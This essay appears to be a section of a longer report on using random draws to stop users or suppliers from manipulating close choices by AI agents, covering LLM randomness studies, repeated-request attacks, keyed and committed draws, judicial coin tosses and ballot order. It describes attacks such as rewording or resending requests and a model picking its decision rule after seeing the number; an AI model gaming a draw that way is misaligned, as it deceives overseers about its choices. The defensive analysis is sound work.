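The method worked well in tests by Misaki and Akiba, who used a standard measure of the distance between two sets of odds, on which lower is better. For an even choice among rock, paper and scissors, DeepSeek-R1 scored 106 when it chose directly and 5 when it used a string. An ordinary random number generator scored about 3. Misaki and Akiba caution that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and that a model may use only the string's first character.

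The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, noticed that Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its "random" strings with the same eight characters. The six other models they tested all strongly favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. If a model repeats a whole string and converts it the same way, it also repeats the choice, however long the string is.

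Their own method, Dual-Seed Comparison, has the model write two 16-character strings, shuffle each and compare them position by position. The model records a 1 where the first string has the higher character code and a 0 otherwise. If both strings have the same biases, each is equally likely to have the higher character. Matching characters count as 0, so if they match with probability *c*, the chance of a 1 is (1 − *c*)/2, or 45 per cent when *c* is 0.1. The 16 digits form a binary number, which the model divides by 65,536 to get a number between 0 and 1.

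In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to spread the correct answers to multiple-choice questions evenly over four positions. With a simplified version of Dual-Seed Comparison, each position received between 24 and 26 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 15 to 38 per cent for String Seed of Thought. The full method outperformed competing methods in most other tests, but some models still produced noticeably uneven numbers with it.

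Neither method is suitable for defending an agent against manipulation. Guo and colleagues warn that an adversary with enough access to the system or knowledge of the prompt can predict the strings. They say nobody should use their method where money is directly at stake, which rules it out for the purchasing agent. The attacker may also be able to influence the string, because the model writes it after reading the attacker's text.

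Xiao and colleagues reduce the bias in another way. They give the model a random 0 or 1 and ask it whether to accept or reject that value, with acceptance probabilities that should produce the desired odds. This cut Llama's average error from about 20 to 6 percentage points. But the method needs a random value from outside the model, and that value alone would be enough to choose between two options at even odds.

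### Who should make the draw

The models need to be given a random number, but they can usually work out how to use it. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied 0.639 by seven to get 4.47, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose purple. Versions of Qwen3 with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for equal odds when they converted supplied numbers in this way.

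Letting a model write its own code to draw the number is less reliable. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Gemini models typically wrote code that set no seed. The results repeated, apparently because the environment that ran the code started from the same state each time. Telling the models to use the current time as a seed helped, but some did not always comply, and requests made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between requests.

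A model can also misuse a good random number. At even odds it could choose candour if the number is below 0.5, or if the number is 0.5 or above. Both rules are fair if the model picks one before it sees the number. If it picks afterwards, it can get whichever result it prefers. In Foster's second experiment, Gemma used the second kind of rule in 201 of its 480 decisions at even odds. Its choices still came out close to half and half, so this is not evidence of cheating. But at even odds every choice fits one rule or the other, so a record of the number and the choice can't show that the number determined the choice.

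An ordinary program outside the model should therefore make the draw. The model can score the options, but the program should fix the list of entries, the odds and the rule for turning the random number into a choice before it draws. It should then carry out the result without asking the model to confirm it. Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy for biased tool selection works this way, because the agent receives only the tool that the program drew.

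This is harder when the model has to carry out the result itself. If the draw selects candour, the model still has to write to the colleague, and it might write something too vague to be useful if the user has persuaded it. The program could send a fixed sentence about the error and let the model add only the details.

### Asking again

An attacker who loses a fair draw may be able to ask for another. If the lottery has *n* entries with equal odds and every request gets a new draw, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

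1 − (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With five entries and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 per cent.

| Entries | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Adding entries to the draw barely helps, since an attacker facing *n* entries needs only *n* tries on average to succeed. The highest-score rule is safer in this respect if its scores are repeatable, because resending a request gets the same answer and the attacker has to find a better message. With a new draw each time, the attacker can keep resending the same message until it succeeds.

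Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can reject results they don't want. If the draw selects candour and the assistant immediately tells the colleague, the user can't undo that by asking again. But if the assistant first tells the user what it is about to do, the user can start a new conversation and hope for a different result. The user could also open ten conversations at once and continue only the one that produced the result they wanted.

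The danger in repeated attempts is a second draw for the same order, for example because a buyer's employee who favours one supplier keeps cancelling and reissuing the order. Separate orders each need their own draw, and a supplier that wins twenty out of a hundred orders has gained nothing improper.

### A draw that stands

The remedy is to make every request about the same decision produce the same result. An agent with a memory could record the first result and repeat it. An agent without one, or with thousands of copies running at once, can compute the draw from information that stays the same:

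1. The program writes down an identity for the decision, such as the number of the purchase order, in a standard form.
2. For each option, it combines this identity, the option's own identity and a secret key, and puts them through a keyed hash function. This is a standard cryptographic calculation that always gives the same output for the same input. Without the key, nobody can feasibly predict the output.
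3. It scales each output to a number between 0 and 1.
4. It chooses the option with the highest number.

Each option is equally likely to get the highest number and win. Asking again doesn't change the result, and every copy of the agent with the same key reaches the same result. For unequal odds, the program can raise each number to the power 1/*w*, where *w* is the option's weight, before comparing them. An option with twice the weight of another then has twice the chance of winning.

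Using a separate number for each option also prevents manipulation by adding or removing losing options. Suppose the program instead picked a position on the list by multiplying a single number, 0.58, by the number of suppliers and rounding up. With five suppliers it would pick the third (0.58 × 5 = 2.9), and with six it would pick the fourth (0.58 × 6 = 3.48). The fourth supplier could therefore win by getting an irrelevant rival added to the list. With separate numbers, adding an option changes the winner only if the new option has the highest number, and removing a loser has no effect.

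Foster's experiments used a simple version of this scheme. The program derived the seed for each draw from a master seed, an identifier for the decision and the number of the draw, so Foster could replay and check every draw. The program never showed the seeds to the model.

Foster's master seeds were meant to make the experiment repeatable, and a defence would need a much stronger key. The seeds are ten-digit numbers such as 2026101701, which look like a date followed by two more digits. An attacker who guessed that pattern would have about 36,500 seeds to check for each year. If each result revealed the winner among five suppliers, eight results would usually be enough to identify the seed. A randomly generated 128-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

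The model must also have no access to the key, because an attacker might get the model to reveal it. Outsiders can't check a draw without the key, so proving that the draw was honest takes further steps.

### What counts as the same decision

A standing draw works only if the attacker can't change the decision's identity. Suppose the program includes the wording of the user's message in that identity. "Please tell me first" and "I'd rather hear about it first" would then count as different decisions and get different draws. With five entries, ten rewordings would again give the attacker an 89 per cent chance of getting the entry they want at least once. The same problem arises if the identity includes the time of the request, the conversation number or the exact contents of a file. If it includes the file's contents, the user could get a new draw by adding a space to the file.

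The identity should therefore consist of facts that the attacker can't easily change, taken from the system's records instead of the model's summary. For the purchasing agent, these could be each supplier's registered company number and the number the buyer assigned to its need for the part, which stays the same if somebody cancels and reissues the order. For the assistant, they could be the user's account, the colleague's account and the kind of decision (here, who hears about an error first).

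An identity can also be too broad. If it names only the type of part, one supplier will win every order for that part, much as it would under the highest-score rule. If the assistant's identity leaves out the report, every later conflict between these two people will get the same result. Adding the report's record number fixes this but lets the user get a new draw by copying the report into a new file. Adding the week instead limits the user to one new draw a week, but two unrelated errors in the same week will get the same result.

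The identity should exclude scores as well. Suppose the assistant's graded odds give the user a 57.4 per cent chance of winning after the warm message. If each new message produced a new draw at those odds, three messages would give the user a 92 per cent chance of winning at least once. If the random numbers stay fixed, the user's overall chance remains 57.4 per cent however many messages of that strength they send, although a stronger message can still turn a loss into a win.

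Even when the random numbers are fixed, the list of options in the draw can change because a model's scores vary from one run to the next. An attacker can therefore keep asking until candour happens to score low enough to fall outside the band. If that happened in 5 per cent of runs, an attacker who made twenty requests would succeed at least once 64 per cent of the time. The agent could average many scores to reduce this variation, or save the first list and reuse it. Either way, evidence that puts one option clearly ahead should still override the draw.

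### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers have argued for years about using randomness to defend image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, often too little for people to notice. Some defences add random noise to the picture or choose at random among several classifiers, so that the attacker can't tailor the changes to one fixed target.

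An attacker can test each change over many draws, average the results and keep a change that works against most of them. According to *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), most defences of all kinds offered only limited protection once attacks became more sophisticated, and randomization had been effective in some contexts but lacked theoretical support.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues had begun to supply that theory by treating the problem as a game between the classifier and the attacker. They showed that for any fixed classifier, some randomized classifier can do better. Their own randomized classifier correctly labelled 55 per cent of a standard set of small pictures under a strong attack designed with the defence in mind, compared with 42 per cent for the usual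 training method.

Suppose an attacker can fool classifier A with one change to a picture and classifier B with another, but no single change fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows it succeeds every time. Choosing between the two by a fair coin toss cuts the attacker's chance of success to one in two, as in matching pennies. If a single change fools both classifiers, the coin toss gives no protection.

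Even useful randomness can fail against repeated attempts. If a doctored picture gets past a filter in 10 per cent of draws, submitting it twenty times gives an 88 per cent chance that it gets through at least once. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should avoid randomness where possible when attackers can see how a defence works. They report that removing it makes a defence easier to evaluate and does not weaken one that is truly robust.

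*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to convert a randomized classifier into a fixed one while keeping its performance. This is possible partly because a picture usually has a correct label. If a classifier outputs that label in 70 per cent of its draws, a majority vote over many draws will almost always return it. A lottery among near-equal options has no correct answer, so a vote over many draws would select the option with the best odds, which restores the highest-score rule. A standing draw avoids this because its result is fixed for each decision but varies unpredictably between decisions.

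In recent experiments, Misaki and Akiba had a language model play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten strong programs that looked for patterns in its earlier moves. When the model used a generated string to choose its moves, it won about as often as it lost. It did worse when its instructions merely told it to choose at random. The programs had no copy of the model to practise on.

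Foster compared pairs of replies from the same model to the same instructions, treating each reply as a separate agent. Without the random-number tool, the two replies agreed on the row player's action at least 83 per cent of the time, except for Gemini at *k* = 4. What an attacker learned from one copy of an agent would therefore usually have worked on another. With the tool, agreement fell to about 50 per cent for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron. Gemma's replies still agreed at least 93 per cent of the time when *k* was 4 or 8, because Gemma seldom used the tool.

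## Predictability, explanation and proof of an honest draw

The unpredictability that protects a lottery from attackers also makes the agent's choices harder for everyone else to foresee, test and trust.

### Four costs of an unpredictable choice

A lottery prevents users from predicting what the agent will do in close cases. For example, before sharing a draft, a user might want to know whether the assistant will report errors to colleagues. If the lottery has even odds, the user can know only that there is an even chance of a report in close cases. The developer can still make the procedure predictable by publishing which conflicts go to a lottery, how close the scores must be and what odds apply, so that the user can plan for both results. The highest-score rule offers little more foresight in close cases, because the user doesn't know the scores or how a later message will change them.

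Like cases can also come out differently. If two users have the same conflict with the same scores, separate draws at even odds give them different results half the time. With five equal suppliers, two identical orders go to different firms 80 per cent of the time. This helps when the aim is to spread orders, but a colleague who heard about an error a day late may resent that someone else heard at once. A keyed draw, which fixes one result for each decision, doesn't prevent this because the two users' cases are separate decisions. Still, the highest-score rule can also give different results when people describe the same near tie differently, and those differences are harder to justify than differences due to chance.

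A lottery can meet a different standard of consistency, procedural regularity, which Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) define in *Accountable Algorithms* as making decisions under announced rules that apply consistently in each case. They base it on the American principle of due process, under which rules must be general and not designed for particular individuals. A lottery meets the standard if every near tie goes through the same draw, whatever the results.

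A third drawback is that testers may be unable to reproduce a run. If the assistant does something harmful, an engineer who repeats the conversation may see it choose differently. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a program that bases a random value on how long it has been running, which depends on what else the computer is doing. Recording the program's whole environment would allow a replay, but they call this unwieldy.

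A draw is easier to replay when a separate program makes it. The engineer can repeat the draw from the saved scores, odds and seed, although the model may not produce the same scores again. The engineer can also force each result in turn and see what the assistant does next. This matters for rare outcomes because an option with a 0.3 per cent chance of being drawn has about a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 ordinary test runs.

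Finally, an operator can hide a biased decision by attributing it to chance. As Kroll and colleagues point out, any result that a random process could have produced looks consistent with that process. Even if a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, a single tails doesn't prove manipulation. A dishonest operator can choose the result and claim the coin decided it, toss several coins and then assign them to decisions in a convenient order, or rerun a program until the favourite wins. A computer can try thousands or millions of draws in minutes, whereas a machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few results an hour.

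### Judges who tossed coins

Courts have disciplined judges for using chance even when the arguments were evenly balanced. In 2001 Judge Helen Brown of Wayne County, Michigan, had to decide where two children would spend Christmas Eve and Christmas Day. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *In Re Brown* (2003), earlier orders conflicted, and the father and the maternal grandparents had "equally compelling arguments". Brown urged them to settle it themselves. When they couldn't, she tossed a coin over the objections of the grandfather and his lawyer, and the father won Christmas Eve.

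The court publicly censured Brown, partly for unrelated failings involving a charity she had founded, and she promised not to settle any more disputes by coin toss. The state's disciplinary commission didn't consider either matter a gross violation on its own. In a concurring opinion, Justice Weaver objected that Brown had based a judicial decision on chance "rather than the law and reason", and wrote that the publicity had damaged public trust.

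In Virginia, Judge James Michael Shull twice tossed a coin in court to decide which parent would get the preferred part of a holiday with their child. He said he wanted to encourage the parents to settle and that neither objected. Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that such conduct suggests that courts ignore the evidence and the law and "subject litigants to games of chance". The court removed Shull from office, but the coin tossing was only one of three violations. In another case, he made an improper telephone call about disputed evidence and twice required a woman to lower her trousers in the courtroom to show a wound. The court called his conduct in that hearing "even more egregious", so his removal doesn't show how it would have punished a coin toss alone.

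The Michigan commission also cited a Louisiana judge censured by that state's Supreme Court in 1976, partly for appearing to decide criminal cases by coin toss. He said he had made up his mind before tossing the coin. Nobody watching could have told whether the toss had determined his decision.

These cases apply most directly to agents that settle disputes or rule on people's entitlements, where the parties expect a decision on the merits. A purchasing agent doesn't owe its suppliers that kind of decision. It can also announce its lottery in advance, whereas Brown took out her coin in the middle of a hearing. But an announcement might not have satisfied Weaver, who objected to chance itself.

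Courts have sometimes demanded a lottery. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, describe the American case of *United States v. Holmes*, which arose in 1841 after people were thrown from an overcrowded lifeboat. The judge objected that nobody had drawn lots to decide who would go overboard. In his view, only such a method put people with equal rights on an equal footing.

In *On Law's Tiebreakers*, the legal scholar Adam Samaha (2010) treats a tie-breaker as a rule that applies only when a higher-ranking rule has failed to settle the matter. It can use a random event, a morally relevant factor or a factor that the main rule has already counted, and each has different trade-offs. A purchasing agent, for example, could draw lots, favour the supplier with better working conditions or give delivery time extra weight.

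Breaking ties by working conditions or delivery time would let the agent give a reason for its choice. But a losing supplier could ask why the main score omits working conditions if they matter. And if delivery time counts in both the main score and the tie-break, a supplier that exaggerates its speed benefits twice.

### Why people reject the coin

Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students, on decisions in which neither side had the better argument. In their main story, a hospital has one intensive care place for two people hurt in a car accident. One is a 69-year-old woman, and the other a 32-year-old man who caused the accident but has longer to live. One group judged the strength of the arguments, while another chose whether to save the woman, save the man or toss a coin.

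The table shows how many people in each group considered the arguments equal or chose the coin. In the second version of the accident story, the questions were about fairness. In the kidney story, one patient had a longer life expectancy and another had a better chance of a successful transplant.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care place | 59% | 17% |
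| Intensive care place, judged by fairness | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney transplant | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

In the medical stories, many people who thought neither side had the better argument would apparently still have refused to toss a coin. In the last two rows, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. People seem to accept a lottery more readily when less is at stake, so a lottery suits routine purchases better than the assistant's conflict.

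When the story emphasized that the two doctors would not give way, to show that reasons had run out, 48 per cent of readers chose the coin, compared with 23 per cent of those who read the ordinary version. But 72 per cent of the corresponding judgement group considered the arguments equal, so much of the gap between judging them equal and choosing the coin remained.

The description of the lottery made a larger difference. Only 30 per cent of participants would "toss a coin" to decide who should be saved, but 67 per cent would "use a random device" and 78 per cent would give both victims "an equal chance". An agent could make its draws more acceptable by describing them abstractly, but this would influence its users through framing.

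Keren and Teigen explain the dislike by separating two kinds of fairness. A coin toss gives equal chances, and participants ranked it as the fairest of four random methods. But people also expect the procedure to rest on reasons, and a coin toss does not. In an unpublished experiment they mention, a doctor who could not decide between two treatments for a single cancer patient tossed a coin. People still disliked it, even though nobody was competing for anything. The assistant's choice between candour and confidentiality resembles this case, so stressing that both options had an equal chance may do little to reassure the colleague.

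People found a coin toss more acceptable when the person deciding might be biased. In a version of the kidney story where the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients, the coin toss's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Keren and Teigen conclude that people see a random choice less as a way to promote justice than as a way to prevent injustice. This gives some support to lotteries as a defence against manipulation, since an agent that someone is trying to influence is in a position like the doctor's. However, 5.5 is barely above the middle of the scale, and the stories were about human doctors, so people might judge a machine's lottery differently.

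The assistant can at least explain why it used a draw. It could tell the colleague that it had good grounds both for speaking at once and for waiting, that its scores for the two options were too close to separate them, and that it therefore chose by a draw at even odds. It could add that the draw prevents anyone from deciding such cases by persuasive wording. The colleague would still have to trust that the draw took place.

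### Counting the results

Repeated cheating should eventually show up in the totals. Suppose a buyer claims to toss a fair coin between two suppliers, but one of them really has a 60 per cent chance. An auditor would usually accept a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest buyer and want an 80 per cent chance of catching a dishonest one. The number of draws needed is about

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

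The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The difference between the true and claimed probabilities is 0.1. The table gives the result for a buyer who fixes some draws in favour of one supplier and leaves the rest fair.

| Share of draws fixed | Favourite's chance of winning | Draws needed to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 in 5 | 70% | 47 |
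| 1 in 5 | 60% | 194 |
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 783 |
| 1 in 50 | 51% | 19,620 |

A purchasing agent might make 194 draws in two months, but an assistant that meets one such conflict a week would need almost four years to make that many. Counting also can't show whether a particular draw was honest. A buyer could toss a fair coin for hundreds of small orders and rig only the most valuable one.

Equal totals don't prove that the draws were unpredictable either. Several models in Foster's experiments came close to an even split by alternating between the options, and would have passed a check of the totals alone. An auditor can test for alternation, the effect of list order and each supplier's win rate, but every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk, would raise at least one false alarm against an honest buyer 64 per cent of the time.

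### The US diversity visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues use the US diversity visa lottery to show what an honest draw requires. The operator must not control the outcome, since it could then choose the winners. It must not be able to predict the outcome, since it could then give its favourites the winning places in advance. The first run must also be binding, so that the operator can't rerun the program and publish the result it likes best.

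*Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions* (Bonneau, 2017) describes how the lottery's computer program numbers the applications within each region and later uses those numbers to put them in random order. An official who could predict which numbers would come first could arrange for a friend's application to receive one.

Publishing the program doesn't rule this out. A blog post from LSE explains that a computer scientist could confirm that the code calls for a random selection, but the selection may depend on the time of day, network activity or mouse movements. Nobody can recreate those conditions later to confirm that the right person won. A lottery with numbered balls avoids the problem by holding the draw in public. The program's own log is also weak evidence because, as Kroll and colleagues note, people can rewrite logs like any other file.

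They propose designing the system so that it can prove four things:

1. It used the same policy for every decision.
2. Its operator had fully specified and recorded the policy before knowing whom it would affect.
3. Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
4. No interested party controlled any random input.

For the visa lottery, this would mean fixing the program and the list of applications before the draw and taking the randomness from a source that officials can't influence. Kroll and colleagues believe such tools could greatly improve the lottery's fairness and legitimacy.

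The US diversity visa lottery for 2012 shows that reproducing a draw doesn't prove it was fair. The State Department cancelled the first results because a programming error had drawn most of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. If the department had committed to the faulty program beforehand, a later check would have reproduced the faulty results. Somebody must also examine the program or prove mathematically that it gives the stated odds. Kroll and colleagues describe methods for such proofs, although verifying a complete program takes a lot of work.

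### Secret beforehand, checkable afterwards

A draw has to stay secret until it is too late for an attacker to use the result, yet outsiders must be able to check it later. A cryptographic commitment makes both possible. It is a short code computed from some information that reveals nothing useful about that information. Nobody can feasibly find different information that produces the same code, so publishing the code fixes the information without disclosing it. An agent could use a commitment as follows:

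1. The program that makes the draw records the options, their scores, the odds and the rule for turning a random number into a choice.
2. It generates a long random seed and publishes a commitment to the seed and the record together.
3. It obtains a public random number that nobody involved could have predicted or controlled.
4. It combines the seed with the public number and makes the draw.
5. It reveals the seed and the record, so that anyone can check them against the commitment and repeat the draw.

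The draw needs the public number because, without it, a dishonest operator could test seeds in private and commit to one that makes its favourite win. With five equal suppliers, the operator would find such a seed after five tries on average. The commitment would still match, and repeating the draw would give the same result.

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a scheme of this kind for choosing which airline passengers to search. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport security, would first commit to a secret value. Officials would then roll dice, and passengers could later check whether the secret value and the dice gave the announced result. Because the agency would commit before the roll, it couldn't choose a secret value that cancelled the effect of the dice.

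For example, suppose five suppliers are numbered 0 to 4, the secret seed is 3 and the public number is 4. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by five, so supplier 2 wins. Whatever the seed, each public number from 0 to 4 selects a different supplier. So if the public number is random, the draw is fair even if the operator chose the seed badly. A real seed must be too long to guess.

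The secret seed protects against attackers, who can also see the public number. If the program used only the public number, a supplier that saw it early could work out who would win and adjust its offer or withdraw.

The public number can come from an existing source. The blog Educated Guesswork reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, uses lottery results or the last digits of stock prices to select volunteers for its nominating committee. Those numbers may come too slowly for an assistant that must answer within seconds.

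The assistant could instead ask the user for a number after publishing its commitment. But it would then know the result before the user did, and a dishonest operator could claim a technical fault and start again. With two options at even odds, one restart raises the chance of the operator's preferred result from 50 to 75 per cent. Equality by Lot's *Large Scale Secure Sortition Part 3* (2021) discusses a more general result, a 1986 proof by the computer scientist Richard Cleve that people can't jointly produce a perfectly fair coin flip unless a majority of them are honest. A practical safeguard is to number every commitment publicly and treat any that the operator fails to open as evidence of cheating.

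Anyone who learned the key to a keyed draw could predict every later draw that used it, so the program could use a new key each month and reveal the old one when the month ends. It would have to save earlier results so that no decision gets a second draw under the new key. The colleague might also have to wait weeks for proof. Cryptographers have developed verifiable random functions, which let the holder of a key prove that each result is correct without revealing the key.

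The buyer must fix the order number before the public number appears. Otherwise an employee who knows the key could try different order numbers until their favourite supplier wins. Kroll and colleagues describe a version of this trick, in which an official rearranges decisions to suit coins already tossed. The buyer could prevent it by registering each order and then using the next public number to appear.

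Full disclosure would also expose the user's draft and the colleague's mistake. The program could reveal the record only to the people the decision affects. Kroll and colleagues also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With such a proof, the assistant could show that it applied its announced rule to the committed scores without publishing them. Kroll and colleagues caution that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

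### Whether the entries were honest

A verified draw shows that chance selected the winner from a particular list, but it doesn't show that the list was fair. *draft-thomson-elegy-vrs*, a proposal for verifiable random selection on the internet, states that it doesn't cover how to assemble the list of options. An operator who favours the fifth supplier could raise its chance from 20 to 50 per cent by entering only that supplier and one other, and every check of the draw would still succeed.

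An operator can also cheat by choosing when to hold a lottery. Suppose two suppliers are always near-equal and each has the slightly higher score half the time. If the operator applies the highest-score rule when its favourite leads and draws lots when the favourite trails, the favourite wins 75 per cent of the orders. This can be exposed only if the agent commits in advance to a rule for which options enter a lottery and records every decision, including those made without one. Each record should list the excluded options, their scores and the reasons for excluding them.

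Disqualifying a winner is another way for the operator to influence the result. Under the internet proposal, if a selected option proves unavailable, the organizers announce this publicly and draw again. They can use a code prepared in advance to avoid waiting for new randomness, but according to the proposal this might give the person running the draw some influence over the outcome. Even with fresh randomness, a buyer who may reject one winner as "out of stock" can raise a favoured supplier's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent in a draw among five. Checking before the draw that every supplier can deliver leaves the buyer little excuse to reject a winner.

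The scores are the hardest part to verify. A commitment proves that nobody changed them after the draw, but the operator could have invented them, or a supplier could have used a flattering description to raise its option's score enough to enter the draw. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee that the rules are good. An auditor could have the model rescore a sample of past decisions, using neutral descriptions and including the options the agent had excluded. If some options repeatedly enter the draw only under their suppliers' own wording, the manipulation has succeeded before the draw begins.

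## Alternatives to a lottery and cases unsuited to one

A lottery reduces accountability largely because it relies on chance, so a designer may prefer a non-random way to stop framing from deciding close choices. Some alternatives break ties differently, while others correct the scores or avoid ties altogether.

### A fixed order of priority

The simplest alternative is to rank the options in advance and, when several are near-equal, take the one that ranks highest. This takes little effort, and anyone who knows the ranking can predict and check the result.

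With only two options, however, a fixed order gives one of them a head start. Suppose the assistant's designers rank confidentiality above candour and use an uncertainty band of 0.05. The assistant then takes the confidential option, telling the user first, unless candour leads by more than 0.05. If candour scores 0.71 and confidentiality 0.65, a message that adds 0.02 to confidentiality's score raises the probability of telling the user first from 0 to 1. With an equal lottery, the probability would rise from 0 to one half. The fixed order keeps the full jump that makes the highest-score rule easy to exploit, but moves it from the point where the scores are equal to the point where candour leads by 0.05.

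Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015), in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*, reject fixed orders in voting as unfair, because an order set from outside favours some candidates and an order copied from one voter gives that voter extra power. One alternative they describe is to draw a new random ranking for each tie and elect the highest-ranked tied candidate, which is the same as an equal lottery. A fixed order therefore differs from a lottery only in using the same ranking for every tie.

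An attacker who can choose their place in the tie-breaking order can win every tie. The Yellow Pages, a printed business directory, listed firms alphabetically within each trade. In *“A” Business by Any Other Name*, McDevitt (2011) found that about 21 per cent of plumbing firms in Chicago used names beginning with "A" or a number, such as A-AAAA Sewer & Drains. In the published version, McDevitt reports that, on average, these firms received five times more service complaints than other firms and charged higher prices.

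McDevitt argues that customers with one small job call the first firm listed, while those with large or repeated jobs search further. A bad plumbing firm can expect little repeat business, so it gains more from customers who don't search. An order that suppliers can influence may therefore favour bad suppliers. The complaint figures are averages, and firms at the top of the list may also receive more complaints because they have more customers.

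Ranking suppliers by age would be harder to exploit, but the oldest supplier would win every tie. When values conflict, the designer sets their order, and the user can't move confidentiality higher. The user can still try to change how the assistant classifies the case, such as by presenting a plea for privacy as a warning about harm.

### Ballot order and its randomization

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court struck down this rule and also held alphabetical order unconstitutional (Ho and Imai, 2008, *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*). The legislature replaced them with a lottery. Officials put each letter of the alphabet in an identical capsule, shake the capsules in a container and draw them in public to set a new order for the alphabet. They do this after certifying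 the candidates, so a party can't choose a candidate whose name will come first.

For statewide offices, this alphabet sets the order in the first of 80 districts. In each later district, the name at the top moves to the bottom, so the candidates take turns being listed first.

Ho and Imai used this system to measure the effect of the order of candidates' names in elections from 1978 to 2002. In primaries, being listed first generally gave major-party candidates an extra one to three percentage points, and it might have changed the winner in as many as 12 per cent of races. In general elections it had no detectable effect on those candidates. Ho and Imai suggest that voters rely more on order when they know little about the candidates and party labels don't help. Language models similarly rely more on order when options are close.

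A random ballot order lets chance decide who gets the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't remove that advantage. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied 29,076 local elections in California, where the random alphabet also applies. Coming first raised a candidate's share of the vote by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points and the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points.

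Rotating the ballot order shares the advantage of first place among the candidates within a single election. The Center for Civic Design (2025) cites a 1998 study of New York City in which this advantage exceeded the margin of victory, so position would probably have decided the result without rotation. New Hampshire used to randomize the order and then rotate it between precincts, but according to Miller's *Election by Lottery* (2010), it dropped the rotation for its 2008 primaries and used one randomly drawn letter, Z, as the starting point for every ballot. Miller raises the possibility that this contributed to Hillary Clinton's unexpected victory there.

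### Averaging over several orders

An agent can score the same options in several orders and average the results. If coming first adds 0.03 to a score, scoring two options in both orders adds an average of 0.015 to each and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so an attacker who controls the order gains nothing from it.

Averaging over a few orders may be enough. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade texts using a rubric, a list of possible scores with a description of each. Changing only the order of the scores in the rubric changed which answer came top for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. Averaging over different orders brought the grades of strongly biased models closer to human ratings. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85 per cent.

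Longer lists of options are harder to handle. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten models built to choose quickly from a list. For each model, they compared its average accuracy with the share of questions it answered correctly in every order they tried. For OpenAI's decision service, that share was 2.2 per cent lower than the average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8 per cent lower with 151. Part of this increase comes from the method, because they tried as many orders as there were options, so models had more chances to fail on longer lists.

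Averaging over every possible order removes the effect of order completely, but five options have 120 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Liu and colleagues recommend a technique called tree attention, in which the model reads each option together with the question but can't see the other options. The order then makes no difference, and the model needs only one pass. Applying this to an existing model lowered its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, but training a model with it from the start did not lower accuracy on average. The designer needs access to the model's internal workings, and may not have it if the agent runs on a model rented from another company.

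An attacker can still influence the choice through wording, because flattering adjectives stay with their option wherever it appears in the list. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve biases in model judges, of which position is only one. Others include favouring longer answers and trusting invented citations.

Averaging can also leave the agent with a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. This helps detect near-equal options, but an agent that has to act must still choose one.

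### Restating options in a standard form

The agent can limit the effect of wording by rewriting every option in the same format before scoring it. For suppliers, this could be a table of price, delivery time and test results. The assistant could reduce the user's warm message to the fact that the user shared the draft in confidence. The assistant already had this information, so the score shouldn't change.

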